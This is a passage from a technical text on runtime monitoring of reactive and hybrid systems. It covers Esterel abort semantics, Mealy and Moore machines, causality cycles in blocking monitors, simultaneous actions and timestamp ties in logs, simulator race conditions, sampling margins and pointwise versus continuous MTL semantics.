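The same ambiguity affects ABRO, the standard first program for Esterel learners. It must output O as soon as both A and B have occurred, and restart whenever R occurs. In *Esterel II*, von Hanxleden (2020) asks what should happen if A, B and R arrive together. Berry's usual version uses strong abortion, so R takes priority and O doesn't appear. Berry's alternative with "weak abort" outputs O.

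These choices can also change what a program counts. Another of Berry's examples measures speed by counting centimetre signals between the ticks of a one-second clock. At each tick, an abort statement ends the count and the program starts a new one. Suppose a vehicle travels exactly 100 centimetres per second, and a centimetre signal coincides with every tick. The program then reports one of three speeds:

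| | abort | weak abort |
|---|---|---|
| New count ignores a centimetre at its start | 99 | 100 |
| New count includes a centimetre at its start | 100 | 101 |

With plain "abort" and a count that ignores its starting instant, neither second includes the centimetre at the tick. With "weak abort" and a count that includes its starting instant, both seconds include it. If the speed limit is 100 centimetres per second, a monitor that counts that centimetre twice raises a false alarm, and one that omits it misses a vehicle travelling at 101.

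Berry's first version of the program avoids the problem by declaring that the two signals never coincide. This is true if the operating system delivers events one at a time, but not if an engineer moves the program to a system that collects inputs and delivers them at regular intervals, because a centimetre and a tick that are close together then arrive in the same instant.

### Responding now or one step later

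The synchrony hypothesis allows an output to depend on an input from the same instant, but some machines cannot respond that fast. Engineers distinguish two kinds of finite-state machine. Let Q be the set of internal states, I the possible inputs and O the possible outputs. The output function λ is

- λ: Q × I → O for a Mealy machine, whose output depends on its state and the current input
- λ: Q → O for a Moore machine, whose output depends only on its state.

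In the rule G(r ↔ g), r is an incoming request, g is the grant that the machine outputs, and ↔ means "if and only if". A Mealy machine can implement this rule with a single state by copying r to g.

No Moore machine can implement this rule, because the initial state alone determines the first output. If that output contains g, the rule fails on every run that begins without a request, and if it doesn't, the rule fails on every run that begins with one.

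The rule G(r ↔ X g) moves the grant to the following step, so a Moore machine with two states can satisfy it. One state records that the last input contained a request and outputs g, and the other records that it didn't and outputs nothing. *A High-Level LTL Synthesis Format (2016)* gives the general recipe of putting X in front of each output. This changes the requirement, so a monitor that still checks G(r ↔ g) will report a violation at the first request even if the Moore machine works as intended.

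The distinction also applies to the monitor. A blocking monitor that is a Moore machine must set its output before the current label can affect it, so it cannot block an action because of a fact that first appears in the same step. A Mealy machine can, which is why designers often use one for a shield, a component that corrects a learning agent's actions.

A formula such as G(write → locked) doesn't indicate whether its author meant it for a Mealy or a Moore machine. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (Jacobs, Pérez and Schlehuber-Caissier, 2023) describes a file format that requires the author to specify this. The format is for synthesis tools, which build a machine automatically from a formula. Its SEMANTICS field gives the kind of machine the formula was written for, and its TARGET field gives the kind the tool should build. The kind of machine can determine whether a solution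 exists. A Mealy machine can implement every specification that a Moore machine can, but a Moore machine cannot implement some specifications that a Mealy machine can, such as G(r ↔ g).

Version 1.2 of the format also covers finite traces, where the repaired rule, G(r ↔ X g), is false whenever the last step has no request. This is because the format uses weak next, which makes X g true at the last step. Jacobs and colleagues say that a one-step trace without a request satisfies a formula of this form, but under their own definition of X it doesn't. The formula G((r → X g) ∧ (¬r → X ¬g)) has the same meaning on infinite traces and avoids the problem on finite ones, because both of its halves are true at the last step.

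### Verdicts that change the action they judge

In Esterel, a signal is present in an instant if and only if some statement emits it in that instant. Every part of the program can read the signal in that same instant, so a program can depend on its own output.

The program "emit S if S is absent", or S = ¬S in logical terms, has no consistent outcome. If S is present, the program doesn't emit it, so S must be absent, but if S is absent, the program emits it, so S must be present. Berry (2002), in *The Constructive Semantics of Pure Esterel*, compares this to the liar paradox. The program "emit S if S is present", or S = S, has two consistent outcomes, because S can be present and emitted or absent and not emitted. Loops like these, in which a signal's presence depends on itself, are called causality cycles.

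A monitor that blocks actions can create a causality cycle. Suppose a program performs a requested action A unless there is a veto V, and the monitor issues V whenever a forbidden A occurs. For a forbidden request, A = ¬V and V = A, so A = ¬A, which no value of A satisfies. Edwards gives an Esterel program of this form that the compiler rejects. One part emits a signal, a parallel part responds with a second signal, and the second signal strongly aborts the first part.

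Approvals can create the other kind of cycle. If the program acts only with approval, and the monitor approves only actions that occur, then acting with approval and doing nothing are both consistent. Both also satisfy the rule G(action → approval), so the rule doesn't determine which one occurs.

The most direct solution is for the monitor to check the request. It issues the veto V if a request arrives and the action is forbidden, and neither condition depends on A. The veto arrives in the same instant as the request, and the action never happens.

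Weak abortion also removes the cycle, because the action no longer depends on the veto in the same instant. The monitor detects the action and stops the program afterwards, so the forbidden action happens once.

A third possibility is to use the veto from the previous instant. Berry advises programmers who find an unintended cycle to check whether they have left out a "pre", the operator that reads a previous value. Adding it here, however, can make the monitor ineffective. Suppose the forbidden action is requested at every instant. It occurs at instant 0, and the resulting veto blocks it at instant 1. Because it does not occur at instant 1, the monitor issues no veto, and it occurs again at instant 2. The action therefore occurs at every other instant, unless the monitor keeps a record of its earlier veto.

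*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2016) avoids cycles by fixing the order of work within an instant. The enforcer checks the input and changes it if necessary, the program runs on that input, and the enforcer then does the same for the output. The enforcer never halts the program or delays an event, because a controller for a physical system has to respond at every instant.

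In one of their examples, the input B must not occur in the same instant as the input A or the output R. If the environment sends A and B together, the enforcer may pass on A alone, B alone or neither. If it passes on B and the program responds with R, the enforcer removes R. It has to choose the input before it knows the output, because the output depends on that choice. Halbwachs and Raymond impose a similar restriction on automatic testing. The observer that decides whether an input is realistic may not use the output from the same instant, because the system computes that output from the input.

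### Which cycles a compiler accepts

A compiler has to reject programs with contradictory or ambiguous behaviour, but it can use different criteria to do so. Lustre compilers reject a program if there is no order in which every value can be computed before it is used. Statecharts, a related graphical language, can divide a step into substeps.

Version 4 of the Esterel compiler also rejected every program with a cycle, and users complained that this was too strict. In one harmless program, O1 depends on O2 if the input I is present, and O2 depends on O1 if I is absent, so the two dependencies never apply in the same instant. Berry's more practical example is a ring of stations that share a communication line. Each station passes on the chance to transmit if it has nothing to send, so the dependencies form a cycle. But at every instant one station holds a token that gives it the first chance,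 which breaks the cycle there.

A more permissive compiler could accept every program that has exactly one consistent outcome for each input. It would try all combinations of present and absent signals, but Kästner's *Embedded Systems* describes this problem as decidable but NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Berry objects mainly that this test accepts programs whose only justification is circular. For example, a program might emit O if O is present and also emit O if O is absent. The only consistent outcome is that O is present. But whether O is present must be determined before either branch can run, and only running a branch can make O present.

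Berry's constructive semantics, which version 5 of the compiler implements, rules out this kind of reasoning. At the start of an instant, the input signals are known to be present or absent, and all other signals are unknown. A signal becomes present once the program must emit it, and absent once no remaining statement can emit it. A branch of a test can run only after the tested signal is known. The compiler accepts a program if these steps determine every signal for every input and every reachable state.

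If a forbidden request arrives, the monitor that judges requests must emit V, so V is present. The statement that performs A runs only if V is absent, so it cannot run, and A is absent. Every signal is known, so the compiler accepts the program. With the monitor that judges the action, A and V depend on each other, so both signals stay unknown and the compiler rejects the program.

With this approach, the compiler also rejects some programs that have exactly one consistent outcome, such as the one that emits O in either case. Berry defends these rejections by translating programs into electronic circuits. He proves that a program is constructive if and only if its circuit settles to stable voltages within a bounded time, whatever the delays in its wires and gates. For some delays, the circuit for the rejected program never settles. The constructive check also takes longer than a search for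 cycles, so Berry still recommends writing programs without cycles where possible.

A blocking monitor and a program that each pass the check may fail it when combined. For example, a program might act when it receives approval, while the monitor approves an action when it sees one. Each passes alone if its input comes from outside. Once each supplies the other's input, neither signal can become known, so the engineer has to run the check again on the combined system.

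## Several actions in one step

A synchronous language puts everything that happens in an instant into one label, which doesn't record the order of events. This is a problem for rules whose verdict depends on order. Suppose an account holds 100 euros and its balance must never fall below 0. Two payments of 60 euros and a deposit of 50 arrive in the same instant.

One way to judge the step is interleaving, which treats simultaneous actions as if they happened one after another. The three transfers have six possible orders. Each row below covers two of these orders, because the payments can swap places.

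| Order | Balance after each transfer | Lowest balance |
|---|---|---|
| payment, payment, deposit | 40, −20, 30 | −20 |
| payment, deposit, payment | 40, 90, 30 | 30 |
| deposit, payment, payment | 150, 90, 30 | 30 |

All six orders end with a balance of 30, but the two with the deposit last take it below 0 on the way and break the rule.

A snapshot check compares each action with the same earlier state. Either payment on its own would leave 40 of the original 100, so both pass. They also pass without the deposit, although the balance then ends at −20 whichever payment goes first.

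### Four verdicts on the same step

A monitor that receives all the transfers in one label can report a violation if some order of them breaks the rule, if every order does, if the state at the end of the step does, or if one of the transfers would break it alone.

| Arriving together | Some order | Every order | End state | An action alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| payments of 60 and 60, deposit of 50 | violation | – | – | – |
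| payments of 60 and 60 | violation | violation | violation | – |
| payment of 120, deposit of 50 | violation | – | – | violation |

For this rule, the monitor doesn't need to try every order. Let B be the balance before the step, P the sum of the payments and D the sum of the deposits. The worst order puts all payments first, so its lowest balance is B − P. The best order puts all deposits first, and it breaks the rule only if the final balance, B + D − P, is negative. Therefore

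- some order violates the rule if and only if P > B
- every order violates it if and only if P > B + D.

Ten simultaneous transfers have 3,628,800 orders, but these two comparisons still decide the matter.

The second condition also determines whether the end state is negative, so "every order" and "end state" always agree for balances. They can differ for rules about actions. Suppose the bank must never pay a certain supplier, and within one step it pays the supplier 60 euros and receives the money back. Every order contains the forbidden payment, but the step ends with the same balance as before.

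The right choice depends partly on whether the transfers had an order. If the bank carried them out one by one and the recorder lost the order, then one row of the first table describes what happened. The compliant and violating runs have the same label, so by Ferrando's condition no monitor that reads only this label can be exact. A monitor that reports a violation whenever some order violates the rule catches every real breach but raises false alarms. Requiring every order to violate the rule avoids the false alarms, but then the monitor misses some breaches. A monitor can also apply both tests and output "unknown" when the results differ.

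If the bank instead adds up the transfers and books only the total, the account never has an intermediate balance. Checking only the end state then gives the correct verdict, because the −20 appears only when the transfers are interleaved.

"Some order" suits rules where a missed violation is worse than a false alarm, such as a pressure limit on a tank. "Every order" suits rules with an automatic penalty, because the monitor then reports a breach only when it is certain. Checking the end state suits limits on what a step leaves behind. Checking each action alone suits rules that depend only on facts no other action in the step can change, such as "no single payment above 100". It doesn't suit rules about the balance, because each payment changes the balance available for the other. The snapshot check misses the overdraft from two payments of 60, and it raises a false alarm over the payment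 of 120 if the deposit came first.

An enforcer also has to choose which action to block. If it processes the transfers one by one with the deposit last, it blocks the second payment, and the account ends at 90 instead of 30. The order of the two payments determines which recipient goes unpaid. Shields for groups of learning agents have to make the same choice, as do monitors for AI agents that call several tools in parallel.

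### Does an event act now or in the next step?

In the bank example, all the actions come from outside. The question becomes harder when one action triggers another, and the designers of Statecharts worked on it for years. A Statechart consists of state machines that run side by side and broadcast events to one another. In the semantics that Amir Pnueli and M. Shalev published in 1991, an event can trigger further transitions in the same step. In STATEMATE, a commercial Statecharts tool, other machines react to the event only in the next step.

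*A Compositional Approach to Statecharts Semantics* (Lüttgen, von der Beeck and Cleaveland, 2000) gives a small abstract example that is easier to follow with events from a bank. An account approves a payment if a request arrives and there is no alarm, and it locks if there is an alarm. A guard running beside it raises an alarm whenever a suspicious request arrives. Suppose one arrives.

- Under Pnueli and Shalev's semantics, the guard raises the alarm and the account locks, all in one step. The account approves nothing.
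- Under STATEMATE's rule, there is no alarm yet when the account reads its inputs. It approves the payment while the guard raises the alarm, and it locks one step later.

The same diagram therefore blocks the payment in one case and lets it through in the other. A monitor for the rule "no approval in a step with an alarm" passes the first run. The second run breaks the rule if the recorder places the alarm in the step in which the guard raises it, but complies if the recorder places it in the step in which the account reacts to it.

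Pnueli and Shalev construct a step one transition at a time. They start with the external events and repeatedly add a transition whose conditions hold, given those events and the ones produced by the transitions already chosen. The step is complete when no more can be added. This guarantees causality, because every event in the step traces back through earlier ones to the external events. They also require global consistency, which means that if a transition fires because an event is absent, no later transition in the step may produce that event. If the construction begins with the approval, which requires that there is no alarm, the guard's alarm then contradicts that choice and the construction has to backtrack.

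Lüttgen and colleagues use a slight variant, in which a transition cannot join the step if it would contradict one already in it. If the approval joins first, the guard's transition cannot join, and the step ends with a payment and no alarm. If the guard's transition joins first, the step again ends with a locked account, so the variant allows both outcomes.

### Why no semantics has every advantage

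Huizing and Gerth proved a result that explains why the dispute lasted so long. As Lüttgen and colleagues report it, no semantics can have all three of the following properties if it describes a step only by the sets of events that go in and come out:

- causality, so that no event in a step causes itself
- synchrony, so that a response belongs to the same step as its trigger
- compositionality, so that the behaviour of a whole system follows from the behaviour of its parts.

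A set of events doesn't record which event led to which. Suppose one component sends a request at once and a receipt when approval arrives, while another sends both only after approval arrives. In a step with all three events, both components have the same label, with approval as the input and the request and receipt as outputs. Now add a monitor that gives approval when it detects a request. With the first component, the request leads to the approval, which leads to the receipt. With the second, nothing happens, because the component and the monitor wait for each other. In this example, the labels of steps without an approval would reveal the difference, since only the first component sends a request in them. Huizing and Gerth's result means that such labels are not enough in general.

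Pnueli and Shalev's semantics therefore gives up compositionality, while STATEMATE's keeps it but gives up synchrony. A semantics without causality would accept steps in which an action and its approval justify each other, like the approval cycle in Esterel.

Lüttgen and colleagues keep all three properties by recording every individual transition, called a micro step, rather than only sets of events. Ticks of a global clock mark the boundaries of each full step, called a macro step, and the clock cannot tick while a transition is still possible. Compositionality holds for the micro steps, and causality and synchrony hold for the macro steps.

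The inputs and outputs of each part in a step may not show how the parts behave together. Esterel programmers therefore repeat the causality check on the combined system, and the same difficulty arises for a blocking monitor.

### Eight choices behind a step

*Big-Step Semantics* (Esmaeilsabzali, Day and colleagues, 2009) compares a large family of modelling languages, including Statecharts, Esterel and Lustre. In all of them, a system responds to an input with a big step, which may consist of several small steps. An action in a small step cannot be affected by the other actions in that step. The paper separates the meaning of a big step into eight largely independent choices for the language designer, one of which is when an event takes effect.

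| Choice | What it determines | In the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | how many actions share a small step, and in what order small steps come | one transfer at a time, or all three together |
| Transition consistency | which actions may share a small step | whether two payments from one account may |
| Maximality | when the big step ends | after one transfer, or when none is left |
| Memory protocol | which values an action reads | whether the second payment finds 100 or 40 |
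| External variable communication | how variables pass to and from the surroundings | when a change by another bank counts |
| Event lifeline | how long an event stays present | how long "payment made" can trigger other actions |
| External event communication | how events pass to and from the surroundings | when an outside request counts |
| Priority | which action goes first if several could | deposits before payments |

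Several of the four verdicts correspond to particular choices. Some languages let an action read the values from the start of a group of small steps, even if other actions have run since. If both payments belong to such a group, each reads 100 euros, so the snapshot check is built into the language.

Most languages that compute each value before using it, as Lustre does, allow only one assignment to a variable in each big step. A programmer then has to compute the new balance in a single equation, as the old balance plus deposits minus payments. There is no intermediate balance, so a monitor can check only the end state.

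A monitor's verdict can depend on how many transitions are allowed in one small step. In an example from Esmaeilsabzali and colleagues, two components run side by side, and the same event makes each of them move to a new state. With the "Single" option, at most one transition can run in a small step, so the model passes through a state in which one component has moved and the other hasn't. With "Many", both components move together and this state never occurs.

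Suppose an event transfers 60 euros from account A, which holds 100, to account B, which is empty. One component subtracts the money and the other adds it. The rule requires the two balances to always total 100. Under "Many", the accounts go directly from 100 and 0 to 40 and 60, which complies. Under "Single", the total between the two actions is 40 if the subtraction comes first, or 160 if the addition does. A monitor reports a violation if it reads every intermediate state, but not if it reads only the end of the big step.

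The result also depends on the event's lifeline. If the event disappears after one small step, the second component never reacts under "Single". The big step then ends with 60 euros missing or 60 euros too many, and both monitors report it.

Esmaeilsabzali and colleagues consider "Single" easier to understand, because a reader considers one transition at a time, but it can produce many possible executions. "Many" avoids this, but two transitions may then assign different values to the same variable, so the language needs a rule for which value the variable takes.

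### Should a monitor see the substeps?

A system can take several small steps without missing an input if it reacts fast enough, as the synchrony hypothesis assumes. Esmaeilsabzali and colleagues name two other reasons: the system's surroundings may wait until it is ready, or a buffer may store inputs that arrive in the meantime. In all three cases, an outside observer may still notice an intermediate state.

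This suggests that a monitor should check the substeps if anything outside the step can act on them. If another program can read the balance at −20 and charge a fee, the overdraft has consequences even if the deposit arrives a microsecond later. The same is true if a substep opens a physical valve. If all the substeps stay inside one computation that nobody can interrupt, their order may depend only on how the compiler arranged the code. A monitor that checks them could report a violation after a software update that changed nothing visible.

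Showing the monitor the substeps also adds positions to the trace. Like extra readings, these can cause false alarms under rules that count steps. The rule that balances add up to 100 doesn't count steps, but it fails in the middle of every transfer.

The engineer doesn't have to make the same choice for every rule if the recorder marks the end of each full step, as Lüttgen and colleagues do with clock ticks. The engineer can then apply the total-balance rule only at ticks and the overdraft rule at every position. Formulas that count steps can count ticks instead.

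### Numbering events that share a time

Another way to keep the order is to put it into the timestamp. Models that combine software with physical processes often use superdense time, in which every event has a pair (t, n). The number t is the real time and n is a whole number that orders events at that time:

(t, n) < (t′, n′) if t < t′, or if t = t′ and n < n′.

If the bank processes a payment, the deposit and the other payment in that order at noon, the three actions receive the timestamps (12:00, 0), (12:00, 1) and (12:00, 2). The balance at noon is first 40, then 90, then 30. A trace with ordinary timestamps could record only one of these values or would have to leave their order unspecified.

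Superdense time records the order of events separately from the time between them, so when one event causes another at the same instant, the monitor can still determine which came first. A rule with a deadline in seconds treats the two events as simultaneous, but an operator such as X can step from the first event to the second.

Numbering the events doesn't settle whether the intermediate balances should count, so a monitor must still be set to check either every pair or only the last pair at each time. Two events can also have the same pair, which raises the original question again for those events. Most importantly, something has to assign the numbers. A simulator that processes events one by one can count them. If two branches of a bank record payments independently at noon, a program that merges their logs can number the payments, but the numbers reflect how it merged them.

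Basin, Gras and colleagues, in *Scalable Online Monitoring of Distributed Systems*, use a similar device for logs. Each observation has an index as well as a timestamp, and a lower index means the observation really came first. At one extreme, the index is a global sequence number, and every rule has a definite verdict. Hardware counters can supply these numbers for a single processor, but a distributed system would need a global clock with very high resolution, which Basin, Gras and colleagues consider often unrealistic. At the other extreme, the index is just the timestamp, and events with equal timestamps have no order.

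Other monitoring tools make assumptions about the timestamps. *POLIMON* (2024) describes a monitor that handles events arriving out of order but requires every timestamp to be unique, which the paper calls a strong requirement for distributed systems. The monitoring language in *TeSSLa* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2018) uses a clock that all components share and allows at most one event per stream at any given time. A payment and a deposit can coincide if they belong to different streams, but two payments at the same time require two streams or a combined event.

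### Logs with equal timestamps

Many logs record time only to the second, so several events often share a timestamp. *Monitoring Usage-Control Policies in Distributed Systems*, by Basin, Harvan and colleagues, concerns an existing application that produced millions of log entries a day. The main challenge was how to treat the different orders in which actions with the same timestamp could have occurred.

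Trying every order is rarely possible. *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* analyzes a related problem, finding out whether a condition held in at least one interleaving or in all of them. With N processes and up to E events each, the worst-case time grows as E^N, so three processes with 1,000 events each could require about a billion steps. The worst case arises when the processes rarely communicate, because messages rule out some of the orders.

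Basin, Harvan and colleagues (*Monitoring Data Usage in Distributed Systems*, 2013) showed that the general problem is intractable. They also identified classes of formulas for which checking one representative trace, with all actions in a single order, gives the verdict for every possible order. In their case study, these classes could express nontrivial policies, and checking a representative trace was feasible on real-world data.

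Basin, Gras and colleagues merge all events with the same timestamp into one observation. They call a formula "collapse-sufficient" if checking the merged trace gives the right verdict whatever the original order of the events. A program can efficiently recognise a large class of such formulas from their form.

Consider the rule that every payment needs an approval in the preceding 60 seconds. Suppose a payment and its only approval both have the timestamp 12:00:05. If the approval came first, the payment complies, and if it came second, the payment violates the rule. The merged label contains both events, so the monitor reports no violation in either case. This formula is therefore not collapse-sufficient, but an engineer can repair it in two ways:

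- accept an approval from any point in the same second, even after the payment
- accept only approvals that are at least one second older than the payment.

Either repair, strict or tolerant, makes the order of actions within a second irrelevant. Basin, Gras and colleagues use both in one policy about medical records. The policy uses the strict repair for authorisation, so a service may process a record only for a user who received authorisation between 1 and 60 seconds earlier. It uses the tolerant repair to identify the user who made the request, so the monitor ignores the order of the request and the processing if both fall in the same second.

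Both repairs change the rule. The tolerant version allows a payment made 0.3 seconds before its approval, while the strict version can report a payment made 0.3 seconds after its approval as a violation. The monitor now gives exact verdicts on a slightly different rule, and someone has to decide whether that rule still serves its purpose. A second rarely matters when people give approvals by hand, but the strict version could reject almost everything done by programs that request and use a permission within milliseconds.

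This approach doesn't suit the balance rule, because whether the two payments and the deposit violate it depends on their order. Merging can also lose actions, because each merged observation is a set, and a set keeps only one copy of identical elements. If both payments appear in the log as "pay 60", the merged label contains a single payment. Without the deposit, the monitor then computes a balance of 40 instead of −20. Giving each payment a unique number prevents this.

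Another response is to approximate, as Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues (2024) do for systems whose clocks may differ by a bounded amount. Their rules concern signals such as temperature or speed. Exact methods for this problem require a lot of computation. Their monitor uses a cautious summary of the possible interleavings instead of considering each one separately, which makes it much faster but less accurate.

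### Logs with imprecise timestamps

Events with different timestamps can also appear in the wrong order if the clocks are imprecise. Google's Spanner database accounts for this by giving each event a time interval instead of a single time. *On Real-Time Monitoring* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2014) examines what an ordinary monitor can conclude when clocks are imprecise.

They assume that every timestamp can be wrong by at most δ, so an event with timestamp τ happened somewhere between τ − δ and τ + δ. A possible timeline gives each event one exact time within its range, with no two events at the same time. The aim is to find out whether at least one possible timeline obeys the rule, or whether all of them do. This is the same choice as the one between "some order" and "every order", but with real times.

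The method uses an existing monitor and changes only its formula, replacing each basic fact p with "p holds at some time within δ of now". The monitor then processes the log as if all its timestamps were exact.

The meaning of a positive result depends on the form of the rule. The guarantee is strongest if the rule only forbids events. For example, a rule might forbid any payment within 10 seconds after a freeze order, with δ equal to 2 seconds. If the timestamps are 12 seconds apart, the real gap could be as short as 8 seconds, so the monitor gives no guarantee. If they are more than 14 seconds apart, the real gap exceeds 10 seconds on every possible timeline, so the monitor can confirm that the payment complied.

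Rules that require something to happen receive a weaker guarantee. For the rule that a payment needs a recent approval, a positive result at a given moment means only that at least one possible timeline complies at that moment, and a negative result that at least one violates the rule there. Neither result shows definitively what happened. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues say that the rules with the strong guarantee are less relevant in practice.

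Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues also give an example that shows why the method is hard to extend. Let δ be 2 seconds, and suppose the log contains one event p at second 2 and one event q at second 3. The rule requires one q exactly one second before p and another exactly one second after it, so no possible timeline with a single q satisfies it. But the changed formula checks for each q separately, and the single q is close enough to both required times. The monitor therefore gives a positive result, having in effect used the same event at two different times. They conclude that the problem may require new specification languages in which a rule can refer to the imprecision of timestamps.

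### Tie-breaking in simulators

In the log examples, the actions had an order but the recorder lost it. In simulators for groups of learning agents, the interface can present moves as simultaneous while the code carries them out in an order. *PettingZoo* (Terry, Black et al., 2020), which introduces a library of such simulators, describes the errors that result.

In most of these simulators, all agents observe the world, all choose an action, and the simulator then computes the next state. Suppose Alice and Bob both see an empty square and try to step onto it. The code processes the agents in list order, starting with Alice, and gives her the square. By the time it processes Bob's move, the square is taken, so Bob has acted on outdated information. Terry and colleagues call this a race condition, because the result depends on the internal order in which the code handles the moves.

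A snapshot check gives the wrong result here for the same reason as with the two payments. Each move onto the empty square is allowed on its own, but only one can succeed. The programmer has to write a tie-breaking rule for every possible conflict, and if one is missing, the learning agents adapt to whatever the code happens to do.

A popular set of open-source simulators for studying how agents manage shared resources had a bug in how it handled simultaneous actions. If two agents acted on resources in the same place, the code did not treat the agents evenly. Terry and colleagues report that the bug went unnoticed for a long time, and they take it as evidence that fair tie-breaking is extremely hard even in fairly simple simulators.

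Their other case concerns the order of moves within a step. In a game called *pursuit*, eight agents try to surround 30 targets. The agents move first, then the targets move at random, and then the simulator checks for captures. A surrounded target can therefore escape before the check, which means, in the terms used for labels, that the simulator reads the fact "surrounded" from the wrong state. Terry and colleagues moved the check by swapping two lines of code, so that the targets' random moves no longer affected the reward. The expected reward of the trained agents rose by up to 22%.

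Terry and colleagues conclude that an interface with simultaneous moves is a poor model of games that run as ordinary code, because the code nearly always updates one agent at a time. In their library, agents act in turn and each receives a new observation before it acts, so Bob sees that Alice has taken the square. They prove that every game with simultaneous moves has an equivalent game with turns, and vice versa, so using turns does not limit which games can be represented. They also concede that these race conditions cannot arise in the physical world, where time is continuous, or in simulators with enough delay between observation and action.

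Taking turns makes Alice's advantage visible, but she still has it because she moves first. It can also change the game if the moves were meant to be simultaneous, since Bob can now respond to Alice. To prevent this, the simulator can collect all the actions before carrying any of them out, which Terry and colleagues consider easy enough. But then Alice and Bob can again conflict over the square, so the simulator needs a tie-breaking rule. A monitor for such a game needs to record both the state in which each agent chose its move and the state in which the simulator carried it out. If it recorded only the state at the time of choice, it would find no violation in either move onto the square. A record of only the later state would lead it to flag Bob for entering a square that was empty when he decided to go there.

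## Violations between samples in continuous and hybrid systems

A recorder can log every state in the sequence a simulator computes, but it can only sample a vehicle's position, which changes continuously. Suppose a vehicle crosses a forbidden strip 1.5 m wide at 20 m/s, which takes 0.075 seconds. A monitor that reads the position every 0.1 seconds detects the crossing only if it takes a reading in that time. If the readings start at a random moment, the monitor misses a quarter of crossings. The miss rate rises with the vehicle's speed and is 62.5% at 40 m/s.

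Repeated crossings don't always make detection more likely. A shuttle that completes each lap in exactly 60 seconds reaches the strip at the same point of the sampling cycle every time, so the monitor detects either all of its crossings or none.

A vehicle that enters the strip and leaves it again between two readings can also produce the same trace as one that stays just outside. By Ferrando's condition, a monitor can then be exact only if an assumption about what the vehicle can do between readings rules out one of the two behaviours.

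A vehicle with computer-controlled brakes is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete switches. Between switches, quantities such as position and speed follow differential equations. A switch can change the equations, as when the brakes engage, or make a quantity jump, as when a ball bounces and its velocity reverses. One use of superdense time is to represent the ball's two velocities at the moment of the bounce.

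### How large a safety margin must be

One useful assumption is a limit on how fast a signal can change. Suppose a signal x(t) must not exceed a limit c, it changes at a rate of at most K, and the monitor samples it every Δ seconds. Between the samples at times 0 and Δ, the signal obeys two bounds:

- x(t) ≤ x(0) + Kt, because it can rise only so far after the first sample
- x(t) ≤ x(Δ) + K(Δ − t), because it has to get back down to the second sample.

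The first bound rises with t and the second falls, so the highest value the signal can reach is where they meet, at (x(0) + x(Δ) + KΔ)/2. If both samples are at most c − KΔ/2, this value is at most c, so the signal stayed within the limit throughout the interval. No smaller margin is enough, because the signal could rise at rate K for half the interval and fall at rate K for the other half.

A monitor that must decide before the next sample can use only the first bound. The signal may rise by up to KΔ before that sample, so the monitor needs a margin of KΔ.

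For the vehicle, the signal is the distance to the strip, which must not fall below zero. With K = 20 m/s and Δ = 0.1 s, the margin is 1 m if the monitor can wait for the next sample and 2 m if it cannot.

| Time between samples | Crossings missed without a margin | Margin using both samples | Margin before the next sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 62.5% | 2 m | 4 m |
| 0.1 s | 25% | 1 m | 2 m |
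| 0.05 s | none | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| 0.01 s | none | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |

The last two rows still need a margin, because a vehicle that clips a corner of the strip may be inside it for only a few milliseconds.

The margins cause false alarms. A margin of 1 m on each side widens the 1.5 m strip to 3.5 m, and a margin of 2 m widens it to 5.5 m. A vehicle driving alongside the strip at a distance of 0.8 m complies with the rule, but a monitor with either margin reports a violation at every sample. With the 2 m margin, the monitor also reports a vehicle waiting 1.5 m from the strip.

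The monitor can avoid some false alarms by using the actual distances measured at neighbouring samples. If these are d₀ and d₁, the vehicle came no closer to the strip between the samples than (d₀ + d₁ − KΔ)/2. For example, a reading of 1.8 m might be followed by one of 0.4 m. The second is inside the 1 m margin, but the vehicle stayed at least 0.1 m from the strip, so the monitor can rule out a violation between the two samples.

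These guarantees fail if K or Δ is too small. If one reading is lost, the interval doubles and so do both margins. An error in the measured position also adds to the margin. A monitor that has to stop the vehicle also needs room for braking. At 20 m/s, a vehicle that slows by 8 m/s every second travels 25 m before it stops, so the monitor must apply the brakes 27 m before the strip.

### Rules read at events or at every moment

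A fact like "locked", which jumps between true and false, has no such margin. Rules about such facts often use metric temporal logic (MTL), which adds time limits to the temporal operators. F_[2,5] p means that p holds at some time between 2 and 5 seconds from now, and G_[2,5] p means that it holds throughout that period.

*On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2019) defines the two standard semantics for formulas in this logic. In the pointwise semantics, the trace is a list of timestamped events, and the operators range only over the times of those events. In the continuous semantics, they range over every moment of real time.

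Suppose a train driver must press a button at least every 10 seconds to show that he is awake. The rule is G(O≤10s press), where O≤10s means "now or within the last 10 seconds". The log contains presses at seconds 0, 8 and 30.

- Under the pointwise semantics, the formula is true. The monitor checks it at three moments, and at each of them the driver is pressing the button.
- Under the continuous semantics, it is false. At second 20, for example, the last press was 12 seconds ago.

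If the log contains nothing but button presses, a pointwise monitor can never report this driver, however long he sleeps.

An engineer could add a tick to the log every second. The pointwise monitor then reports a violation at second 19, the first tick more than 10 seconds after the driver's press at second 8. But if the driver presses the button again at 18.5, the monitor detects no violation at second 18 or at 18.5, and it misses the violation during the half-second in between.

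A formula can also be false under the pointwise semantics but true under the continuous semantics, as an example from Ho and colleagues shows. The formula F F_[1,1] p means that at some later moment, p is exactly one second away. Suppose the log starts with an event at 0 seconds, and its only other event is p at 1.5 seconds. The formula is true under the continuous semantics because p is one second away at 0.5 seconds, but false under the pointwise semantics because no event occurred at that time.

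Rewriting the formula doesn't always solve the problem. Any pointwise formula can be translated into an equivalent continuous one by marking every moment without an event as "silent" and making the operators skip those moments. But some continuous formulas have no pointwise equivalent, because MTL is strictly more expressive under the continuous semantics, a result that Ho and colleagues credit to a 2006 paper by Prabhakar and D'Souza. The gap comes from MTL's operators, since first-order logic with order and distance in time can express the same rules under both semantics. Ho and colleagues add two more general versions of "until" and "since", which restore the missing expressive power for logs of events.

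In the train example, the timestamps show exactly when the driver did not press the button. The log therefore contains everything the monitor needs, and the engineer only has to choose the right semantics. Memory can still be a problem, because a second can contain any number of events, and a monitor for MTL may have to store the time of each one. Monitor developers often assume a maximum number of events per unit of time.

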